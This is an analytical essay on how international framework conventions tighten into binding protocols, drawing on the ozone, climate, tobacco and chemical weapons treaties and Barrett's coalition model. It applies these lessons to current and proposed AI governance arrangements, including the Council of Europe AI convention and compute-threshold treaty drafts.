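The United States left the tax talks in February 2025. Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* argues that this might allow a more ambitious agreement, since American companies must follow the tax laws of the countries where they do business. But the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies, so its absence may not leave the others as free as Eurodad hopes.

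The UN Convention against Cybercrime already defines crimes and sets rules for sharing electronic evidence, so it is not a thin framework. Governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and some now want a protocol before anyone has seen how the convention works. China's proposal would add offences such as online gambling and deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's would add extremism, offences involving historical content and a general clause for other harmful acts online (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

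The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants proof that the convention is inadequate and that no other treaty fills the gap. The convention's rules also delay protocols, because it must have at least 60 members before they can consider adopting one.

Anjum and Abdalla fear that broad new crimes and surveillance powers would be used against journalists and dissidents. Their objection applies to any count of protocols, including the table above, because a second agreement with precise duties is not necessarily an improvement. A protocol that required governments to punish online speech would count the same as the waste and tobacco protocols.

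### Starting with specific duties

States can also put the specific duties in the first treaty. The main example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators completed in September 1992. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and it required members to destroy their stocks within ten years of its entry into force. Members must declare their weapons and relevant chemical factories to a permanent organisation, whose inspectors check them. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, although none did so in the first 25 years.

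The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and now has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Israel signed but has not ratified it, while Egypt and North Korea never signed. Russia and the United States missed the deadline for destroying their stocks, even after a five-year extension, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again.

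So large military powers can accept strict duties and inspections without a thin treaty first. It is much less clear that skipping that step saves time. The convention took less than five years from adoption to entry into force, compared with a median of 11 years for the framework conventions and their first protocols, but most of the arguing took place before it was adopted.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Specific duties in force | Total |
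|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 1982 | 1989 | 7 years |
| Climate (Kyoto Protocol) | 1991 | 2005 | 14 years |
| Chemical weapons | 1980 | 1997 | 17 years |
| Tobacco (illegal trade protocol) | 2000 | 2018 | 18 years |

Counting from the start of talks, the chemical weapons treaty took longer than the ozone and climate treaties and about as long as the tobacco protocol. It also had earlier agreements to build on. A 1925 protocol had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the 1972 convention on biological weapons required its members to keep negotiating about chemical ones.

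One-step treaties can stall too. Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, with a clear ban and a worldwide monitoring network. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Comparing the two forms by counting treaties also makes the one-step method look more reliable than it is, because one-step talks that fail before adoption usually leave no treaty to count. When talks on a framework's protocol fail, the framework remains on record as evidence.

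## Why some framework treaties tighten and others stall

All seven of the older conventions eventually got a protocol with specific duties, but only the ozone treaty's members went on to ban most of the harmful activity in nearly every country. Economists look for the reason in what each state gains by joining a treaty or staying out. Lawyers and political scientists argue more about design, especially whether a thin treaty helps states reach a strict one or lets them put it off.

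### Barrett's model of who joins

The economist Scott Barrett set out an influential model in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because nobody can force a state to join a treaty, an agreement in the model lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) reduces the problem to a few lines of arithmetic.

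There are N identical states, and each either cuts its pollution or does not. A cut costs the state that makes it c, and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of b. Because b is less than c, no state would cut on its own. The k members of a treaty decide together, and Barrett assumes that they all keep their word. Each member gets b from every member's cut and pays c for its own, so the group has a reason to cut only if

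k × b ≥ c

The stable group is the smallest k that meets this condition.

Suppose there are 20 states, b is 2 and c is 5. Two members would each receive 4 and pay 5, so they would not cut. Three would each receive 6 and pay 5, for a gain of 1. If Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, were one of the three and left, the other two would stop cutting and Norland would get nothing, so it stays. A fourth state would not join, because it already gets 6 without paying anything, and as a member it would receive 8, pay 5 and keep only 3.

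| States that cut | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 105 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 140 |
| 20 | 35 | – | 700 |

All 20 states would be far better off if everyone cut, but only three join the treaty, and it achieves 15% of the possible gain.

If the cost rises from 5 to 39, the treaty needs all 20 states, because with only 19 members, each would receive 38 and pay 39. If any state left, the rest would give up, so nobody leaves. But each state gains only 1. Barrett concludes that a treaty of this kind can keep every country in only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

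Barrett finds the same limit when states deal with each other year after year and can punish a cheat by suspending their own cuts, because the threat has to be believable. Suppose all 20 states are cutting and Norland skips a year. To punish it, the other 19 would have to stop for a year while Norland resumed cutting to make amends. Each of them would get 2 that year instead of 35, so they would do better to forgive Norland, and Norland can expect them to. The threat works with three states, where punishing brings 2 and forgiving brings 1, but with four, forgiving brings more.

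### Trade measures and entry-into-force thresholds

Suppose the members also restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.5. If m other states have joined, Norland gets 2m − 0.5m by staying out and 2(m + 1) − 5 by joining.

| Other states already in | Norland's gain outside | Norland's gain inside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 11 |
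| 19 | 28.5 | 35 |

A state gains from joining once seven others have joined. Each additional member then makes staying out worse, so membership should grow to 20. With fewer than seven, states prefer to stay out, so the old three-member treaty is also stable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe linking trade to a problem like climate change as, at best, a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do.

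The same rules can therefore leave a treaty stuck or lead every state to join, so governments need a way to get past seven members. An entry-into-force threshold can provide one. If the treaty binds nobody until eight states have ratified it, Norland can ratify early without the risk of paying for cuts alongside only two or three others. Once eight have ratified, each of the remaining twelve gains by joining.

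A threshold achieves much less without trade measures. Governments could require all 20 states to ratify, so that a single refusal would stop the treaty. But if 19 had ratified, each could still gain 33 by going ahead without Norland. They would be tempted to lower the threshold, and Norland could count on that. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their threshold requires, and he suspects that the clause usually helps states coordinate but does little to stop free-riding. Kyoto's history fits this fairly well, since its threshold gave Russia bargaining power but did not bring in the United States.

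The example also leaves out the losses that trade restrictions cause for members' own exporters and consumers. Barrett warns that a penalty large enough to deter outsiders may be too costly for members to carry out.

### What the model leaves out

Barrett acknowledges that real countries are not identical. One large producer can matter more than a hundred small ones, and states that gain a lot from a treaty can pay others to join, but the simple model includes neither possibility.

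Later models, several of which Karp (2018) describes, also allow for larger treaties. Patient countries may stay in a large agreement if they expect one departure to shrink it to a handful of members, though Karp thinks the strategies behind this result may be implausible. In a model by Battaglini and Harstad, members choose how long a treaty will bind them. A long treaty lets them invest in clean technology without worrying that the investment will weaken their position in the next negotiation, and this can keep many countries in the treaty. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler 2024) adds domestic politics. Politicians often want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to spend while in office themselves. More countries sign because a treaty binds those politicians' successors.

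Economists have also questioned how general the small-group result is. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that the consensus on small groups grew out of examples with particular equations. The model is therefore unreliable for forecasting how many states will join a real treaty, but it does show why agreement on the goal is not enough.

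For framework conventions, the model's most important omission is that b and c can change. States adopt thin treaties partly because they expect to learn more about the harm, which could raise b, and to find cheaper alternatives, which would lower c. Cheaper technology helps most once it makes a cut worthwhile for a country acting alone. If c fell from 5 to 1.5 in the example, every state would cut without a treaty, whereas a fall from 5 to 4 would only reduce the stable group from three states to two.

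### Who gained from acting alone

Barrett argues that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large compared with the cost that each industrialised country would have wanted a ban even if no other country followed. Elsewhere he cites a 1988 assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which put the benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. By the same estimates, the United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, for the same cost, if it had made the cuts alone.

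Most of these benefits came from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, so the totals depend heavily on the value assigned to a life and the length of the period counted. The conclusion depends much less on these choices, because even a tenth of the estimated benefit of acting alone would be more than six times the cost.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the contrast between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols to American self-interest. He cites an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Most of the benefit from American cuts would go to other countries, and Kyoto set no emissions limits for the largest developing countries.

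According to Orszag and Dinan's (2011) summary of Sunstein's argument, Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Sunstein thinks each country followed its own perceived costs and benefits. If governments simply differed in how much they liked environmental treaties, each country should have taken the same side both times.

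Economists disagreed about whether Kyoto was worth its cost. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the global benefits should exceed the costs if governments cut emissions where it was cheapest, but he feared that they would not. The estimates are also old, and solar power has become far cheaper since. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, considers cost-benefit analysis itself unreliable and argues that governments may act on climate for other reasons.

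A large net benefit made strict limits on ozone-depleting chemicals possible, but it did not determine when governments would accept them. American interests were much the same in 1985, when governments failed to agree on any limits, and members of Reagan's own cabinet still opposed deep cuts in 1987. The net benefit also did not bring in poorer countries or stop factories from moving to states outside the treaty. In Barrett's view, the protocol itself had to solve those problems, with payments for the first and trade restrictions for the second.

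### The case for starting thin

In Barrett's model, states know what they want before they meet, but defenders of thin treaties think meetings, shared data and growing trust change what states will accept.

Bodansky and Diringer (2010) make this case most fully in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*. When European governments adopted the air-pollution convention in 1979, they disagreed about how serious acid rain was. The convention paid for monitoring and research, which reduced the uncertainty and helped persuade governments that they needed limits. States can also try a rule before they commit to it. In the 1980s they set up a voluntary system under which exporters of dangerous chemicals and pesticides asked the importing country for consent, and in 1998 they made it binding.

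States can take decades to trust a treaty's institutions. They adopted the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, but its court did not exist until eight years later and had issued only nine judgments by 1970. At first, many governments would not let it hear cases against them. By 2010 every member accepted its authority, and it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

Enforcement can grow in the same way. Members of the convention on trade in endangered species created a standing committee in 1979. The committee later began to recommend suspending trade with countries that persistently broke the rules, although the treaty contains no specific provision for this.

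All of these regimes developed, but Bodansky and Diringer don't claim that regimes always do. They note that some have moved backwards, and that gradual progress on climate change might be too slow to prevent catastrophe. They still defend the gradual approach as the most politically promising.

Members of a thin treaty can build trust and share data only if they take part, and many have not. For 1987, 19 of the 64 parties to a convention on dumping waste at sea reported their permits. For 1989, 25 of the more than 100 parties to the endangered species convention reported on their trade (DiMento 2003, in *International Environmental Law*).

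### Fifty environmental treaties

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the optimistic view in 1996, arguing that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little. They argued that states avoid deep cooperation because they are unwilling or unable to provide the enforcement it would need. In 2000, Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom extended the argument to treaties that start thin and rely on discussion to become stricter.

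For *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) and his colleagues read 50 environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. They found that 35 had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten named a specific sanction, fine or other means of enforcement, and five were too vague to classify.

The team then scored each treaty for depth, based on how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed it, and for the strength of its enforcement. Deeper treaties usually had stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores (1 would be a perfect match).

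To test thin starts directly, the researchers compared two groups of the 50 treaties. Fourteen began with wide membership, soft duties, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercive enforcement. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others later. The median treaty in the second group was 53% deeper than the median in the first, where nearly a third of the treaties appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the stricter treaties grew by an average of 308%.

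Downs himself calls the depth scale crude, and there are other reasons for caution. The scores compare behaviour before and after a treaty, so they include changes that would have happened anyway. Average growth of 308% means membership roughly quadrupled, but a treaty that grows from five members to 20 may still be smaller than one that started with 100. About two-thirds of the treaties that started thin also achieved something.

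The most serious problem is that governments tend to adopt thin treaties when they cannot agree on limits, as they did with acid rain in 1979 and CFCs in 1985. Thin treaties would therefore look worse than strict ones even if starting thin had helped. Downs and his colleagues controlled for the number of members but not for the difficulty of the problem. Downs accepts that a small, strict treaty is of little use if it leaves out the states that matter, and gives the example of developing countries agreeing among themselves to ban research on missile defence.

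Both sides cite world trade rules, which began in the 1940s with no system for settling disputes and now have a compulsory one. Bodansky and Diringer see this as trust building up over decades. Downs points out that governments agreed to reduce trade barriers further in the 1990s only together with stronger enforcement. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is over what causes the change. Downs thinks prices and technology matter more than discussion, and argues that American CFC producers supported the Montreal Protocol because they had quickly developed substitutes. DuPont's statements from the time don't fit this well, since the company still expected to need about five years to develop substitutes.

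Lawrence Susskind, who studies environmental negotiation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994) that the two-step form delays action because governments spend years on a convention and then have to start again on the protocol. DiMento reports that Susskind also found that the best-known global treaties had failed to reverse environmental damage. Susskind does credit them with some gains, such as protecting 30 million hectares of wetlands.

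The median delay between a convention and its first protocol is more than five years. But this is a reason to avoid framework conventions only if governments could otherwise have agreed on limits sooner. Formal talks on the chemical weapons treaty, which had no thin treaty before it, lasted from 1980 to 1992. Susskind's objection is strongest where a convention makes governments feel that they have done enough. David Freestone, a lawyer whom DiMento quotes, warned that treaties nobody carries out may be "worse than worthless" if they give the impression that all is well.

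Laboratory evidence on Paris-style reviews supports the critics. In a pledge-and-review experiment that Barrett ran with Astrid Dannenberg (summarised in Barrett 2016), adding a review led groups to set higher targets, and pledges rose as a result, but players did not contribute more. The experiment probably understates what reviews can do in real politics, because its players had no voters or campaign groups to answer to. Still, the result matches the record of climate pledges so far fairly well.

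### A review of 224 studies

The most comprehensive evidence on treaty design is in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team looked for every study that had statistically measured a treaty's effects. One of the researchers told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. These covered 53 treaties.

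Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security. Poirier and Hoffman add that some of these treaties may lack good studies, which is a weaker conclusion than their title suggests.

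The study compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to make these treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. If so, conventions whose only firm duties are to report and attend reviews are less likely to work. However, governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the penalties would not be the reason they comply. Trade treaties are also easier to enforce, because members can deny the benefits to a country that breaks the rules, whereas nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer.

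The review's findings on timing give some support to defenders of thin starts. Studies that measured change from the date of signature found the largest effects. According to Hoffman, effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. He and his colleagues think negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duties that follow. But governments may also sign when they are about to change their policies anyway, as Murdoch and Sandler argued about the early cuts in CFCs. An average over 53 treaties also can't show that any particular one failed, and the ozone treaties are the obvious candidate for an exception.

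### Nine conditions that went with tightening

The model and the case histories suggest nine conditions that make tightening more likely. Four follow fairly directly from Barrett's work. An effective group is easier to form when only a few actors are decisive. If leading states gain from acting early, they don't have to wait for everyone else. Disadvantages for states that stay out discourage free-riding, and payments can bring in states that would otherwise lose by joining.

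The other five come mainly from the cases. Affordable substitutes, or at least some support from industry, reduce opposition at home. Governments need a measurement of the harm that they all accept and a way to verify what other states are doing. A rule that allows limits to be tightened without new ratification keeps reluctant legislatures from delaying the next step. A mandate with a deadline brings governments back to negotiations after adopting the framework.

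| Condition | Ozone | Kyoto | Paris | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisive actors | Yes, a few producing countries and firms | Partly, a few large emitters but sources everywhere | Partly, as for Kyoto | Partly, four large companies but many national markets |
| Leading states gain from acting early | Yes | Mostly no | Partly, as clean energy gets cheaper | Yes, through better health at home |
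| Affordable substitutes or industry support | Partly in 1987, yes soon after | Mostly no | Partly | No, the industry resisted |
| Accepted measurement of harm | Partly in 1987, yes from 1988 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Costs for outsiders | Yes, trade restrictions | No | No | No |
| Payments to losers | Yes, from 1990 | Partly, through credits and spare allowances | Partly, but governments dispute the amounts | Very little |
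| Verifiable conduct | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly, since laws are visible but smuggling is not |
| Tightening without new ratification | Yes, for listed substances | No | Partly, but each state sets its own pledge | No, only non-binding guidelines |
| Mandate with a deadline | Yes, a protocol by 1987 if possible | Yes, by 1997 | Yes, a treaty by 2015, then pledges every five years | None in the convention |

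Several of these entries are debatable. Tobacco, for example, has few decisive actors if one counts companies, but the duties fall on governments. For ozone, only some of the conditions were in place when governments accepted the 50% cut in 1987, and the rest developed before the complete phase-out. Tightening may itself have helped produce some of them, because a firm deadline gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes.

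The list is also incomplete. In research on health treaties, Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen identified three features of effective agreements, which *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* applies to a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. Two of them, incentives that match states' interests and institutions that promote compliance, overlap with the table. The third is a strong coalition of campaigners with the resources to push governments. The lawsuit that forced the American government to set a timetable for regulating CFCs suggests that such a coalition belongs on the list too.

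Four cases can't show which of the nine conditions matters most. The ozone treaty is the only one of the four whose members repeatedly tightened binding limits, and the only one that met all nine conditions, at least in part. Any one condition could have been decisive, or several might have been needed together. Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and these cases cover at most four of them. Kyoto and Paris also address the same problem under the same convention, so they are hardly independent. The list of conditions comes partly from these treaties, so its fit with them doesn't test it.

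Some conditions also depend on others, so ranking them separately would make little sense even with more cases. Members can restrict trade with outsiders only if they can tell who is making the product, and the ozone fund was affordable because substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap.

The cases can at least show which conditions are not sufficient or not necessary. A deadline is not enough, because Kyoto's negotiators had a mandate with a deadline and met it but still lost the largest emitter. Accepted science is not enough either, because governments knew that smoking kills and still adopted only one protocol on tobacco in more than twenty years. A first set of binding duties does not require industry support or costs for countries that stay out, since governments agreed to tobacco health warnings and advertising bans without either.

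## What second step existing AI agreements and proposals provide for

A mandate to negotiate further by a set date is one of the few conditions for tightening an agreement that negotiators can write into its text. Governments already have one treaty on AI and several looser arrangements. The chances that any of them will lead to limits depend partly on whether members must negotiate further, by what date, in which body and under what voting rules. They also depend on whether the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, both take part.

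| Arrangement | Duty to negotiate further | Deadline | Body | Voting rule | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No, members only consider additions | None | Conference of the parties and Committee of Ministers | Every party must accept an amendment | The US has signed but not ratified; China is outside |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No | None for a treaty | General Assembly, if it chose to start talks | Majority vote | Both are UN members; the US opposed the panel |
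| US–China dialogue (2026) | None announced | None for an agreement | Officials and leaders' summits | Both must agree | Both |
| White House accord (2026) | No | None | US government and six companies | None | Only the US |

None of the four obliges anyone to negotiate limits on frontier AI. The autonomous-weapons talks have a 2028 deadline, but they cover only weapons.

### The Council of Europe's convention

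The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The preamble mentions the treaty's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues.

The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires members to "adopt or maintain" measures to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes, and to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. A country whose laws already do this need not change anything. Most of these duties are general, and the duty to report within two years of joining is procedural. A few duties are firmer. For example, each member must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must give people whose rights an AI system affects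 a way to complain. Members must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, but they do not have to ban any.

The convention sets no limit on training and no standard for testing frontier models. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a large gap for frontier AI because a company can train a very capable model and use it internally for months before releasing it. The text does not settle whether internal use counts as making a system available.

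### How companies and security services dropped out

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study based partly on interviews, describes negotiations dominated by the European Commission and the United States. The Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a country exempted them. The American negotiators, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. The Americans did not want to commit to rules for AI companies before Congress had decided how to regulate them.

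The Americans mostly got what they wanted. For all other private companies, each member must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, which it had already passed.

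Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in describing most private activity as exempt, because members still have some obligation to each other. But if the imaginary country Norland declared a voluntary code for its AI companies to be an appropriate measure, other members would have little basis for objecting. The ozone convention's duty to take "appropriate measures" had the same weakness.

Although the American position removed most duties on companies, American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, so that governments that disregard human rights could not use security as an excuse. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act. The final text excludes defence altogether. Because of the European position, it also does not require members to apply the convention to activities that protect their national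 security, including those of their security services.

Companies seem to have expected little trouble from the text. Hoxtell notes that their attendance at the plenary sessions fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. Campaign groups objected strongly, but governments had kept them out of the drafting group.

### No date for a second negotiation

The convention's conference of the parties has the task of "considering the possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention", but no duty to propose anything. The text sets no date for the conference's first meeting. The organisation's Secretary General calls meetings "whenever necessary" or when a majority of the parties asks. The 1992 climate convention, by contrast, required its members to review at their first meeting whether their commitments were adequate.

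Amendments are harder to adopt than under the ozone treaties. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, must approve an amendment, and it takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Norland could therefore block an amendment for everyone by refusing it, whereas under the Vienna Convention's rules the others could go ahead without Norland.

As a separate treaty, a protocol could avoid this veto, although the convention sets out no procedure for adopting one. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has nearly the same clause about supplements, and governments added protocols to it in 2003 and 2022. So the lack of a mandate does not rule out a second step. But the United States, which belongs to the cybercrime convention, never joined its 2003 protocol on racist material online.

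The AI convention does not yet bind anyone. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but in late October Overheid.nl listed no other ratifications among the 21 signatories. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027. The tobacco convention needed forty ratifications and entered into force within 21 months of its adoption.

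The threshold also does not depend on which countries build AI. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and the EU could together bring the convention into force. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations. Countries that did not take part can join only by invitation, and any existing party can refuse its consent, although Hoxtell calls the convention universally open.

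### The case for a weak text

The convention's defenders accept that it is weak and argue that this has advantages. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible treaty with many members to a strict one with few. Their companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway, so Europeans lost little protection by accepting a weaker treaty. Broad principles should also stay relevant as the technology changes. A government with no AI law can use the convention as a starting point, with help from HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. Judges can use the convention when they apply existing rights to automated decisions.

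This is a reasonable defence of a treaty about human rights in public services. If a Norland welfare office used software to stop someone's benefits, the duties to keep records and hear complaints could really help that person. But the negotiators weakened the text to attract the United States, which has not ratified it. Supporters compare the treaty with the cybercrime convention, which has lasted more than twenty years without depending on particular technologies. The cybercrime convention, however, requires its members to criminalise specified acts, such as breaking into a computer system, so its success is poor evidence for a treaty made up mostly of principles.

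### A scientific panel and an annual meeting

The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts publish an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments and others discuss AI policy at the Dialogue, and the Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

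Unlike the ozone treaty's expert panels, whose assessments feed into a procedure for changing limits, the UN's AI panel reports to a meeting that has no limits to change. Its reports could still affect what governments are willing to accept, as the UN climate panel's findings seem to have done before Kyoto.

The General Assembly could also open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did on tax. China would probably prefer this route to one led by Western governments. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by mostly Chinese experts with some from Europe and elsewhere, calls for a framework centred on the UN. China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A majority vote could start talks without American support, but it could not make the United States join the resulting treaty.

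### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

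Before the two leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

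After the meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". It also quotes a more general statement from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control. These statements are compatible, but a country could accept Xi's wording without accepting Bessent's. In a treaty, the two governments would have to agree on one version and define a "major" action.

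The dialogue's main advantage is that it includes the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Their joint climate announcement in 2014 helped make the Paris Agreement possible, but governments were already negotiating that treaty to a deadline, and the AI dialogue has no such negotiation to contribute to.

Other disputes could also disrupt the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

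### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court, and the accord is not an agreement between states.

Such promises can still lead to law, as the voluntary consent system for exports of dangerous chemicals did. If outside audits became routine at American AI companies, a later treaty requiring them would cost those companies less. But the accord commits nobody to pursue such a treaty, and it does not apply to Chinese developers.

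### Adding protocols to an AI convention

Researchers have proposed several treaties that would go further. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggest a framework convention on global AI challenges. It would set common aims for sharing AI's benefits, managing its largest risks and making decisions about it that people accept as legitimate. Protocols would then add specific commitments.

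Splitting the subjects up means that a dispute over sharing benefits need not delay an agreement on safety. It also lets the few countries with frontier developers start on a safety protocol by themselves. But listing possible protocols does not oblige governments to negotiate them. Joossens listed eight for tobacco, and governments have adopted one.

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention with a wide scope. On issues where states already agree, the convention itself would contain precise obligations and the means to carry them out. The tobacco convention did something similar with its rules on health warnings.

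Recent statements from Washington and Beijing suggest that those first duties might include a procedural duty to report serious incidents and a substantive ban on leaving major military decisions to AI. Rules that states already agree on may change very little, which was Downs's explanation for why states comply with most treaties. Such rules might still be useful if they gave governments practice in exchanging information, as the air-pollution convention did.

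Negotiators could also require members to accept at least two protocols, as the conventional weapons treaty does. This would prevent a government from joining an AI framework convention without accepting obligations beyond the convention itself. But the government could choose the two protocols that were easiest for it to comply with, unless the convention specified which ones it had to accept.

### Limits from the start

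Scholefield and colleagues (2025) propose a "conditional" safety treaty. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable.

Governments could sign this without agreeing that frontier AI is dangerous today, because they would be agreeing only to what happens if an audit finds that it is. They would then not have to negotiate again before someone could stop a dangerous model. But they would still have to agree on what counts as unacceptable, and a state whose company was about to lose a valuable model would have a strong reason to dispute the audit.

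*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* skips the framework stage. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations from the outset. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many.

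| Size of training run, in operations | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report to a new agency beforehand; the agency can monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council allow an exception |

Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling, of 10²³ operations. Member states would also have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that the agency monitors. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

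The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Even if a company in Norland could run 16 chips at full capacity outside the monitored facilities, it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But it could reach 10²² in about a week, so the reporting rule would be much easier to evade than the ban.

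The draft's rule for tightening goes further than the Montreal Protocol's. The agency's director could lower the training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. The council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then decide by simple majority.

The council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to impose a stricter limit on the United States and China. Even adjustments under the Montreal Protocol need six months' notice and a two-thirds vote. Rapid AI progress may justify a faster procedure, but governments with frontier developers would probably resist one that let other members outvote them so easily.

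The draft acknowledges that its authors are not policymakers and that several treaties would probably share the work in practice. It also acknowledges that some governments would prefer smaller steps first, but advises against this because it considers the situation already out of hand. One of its precedents, however, supports starting with smaller steps. The draft notes that states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it many of its inspection duties.

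### When limits would end

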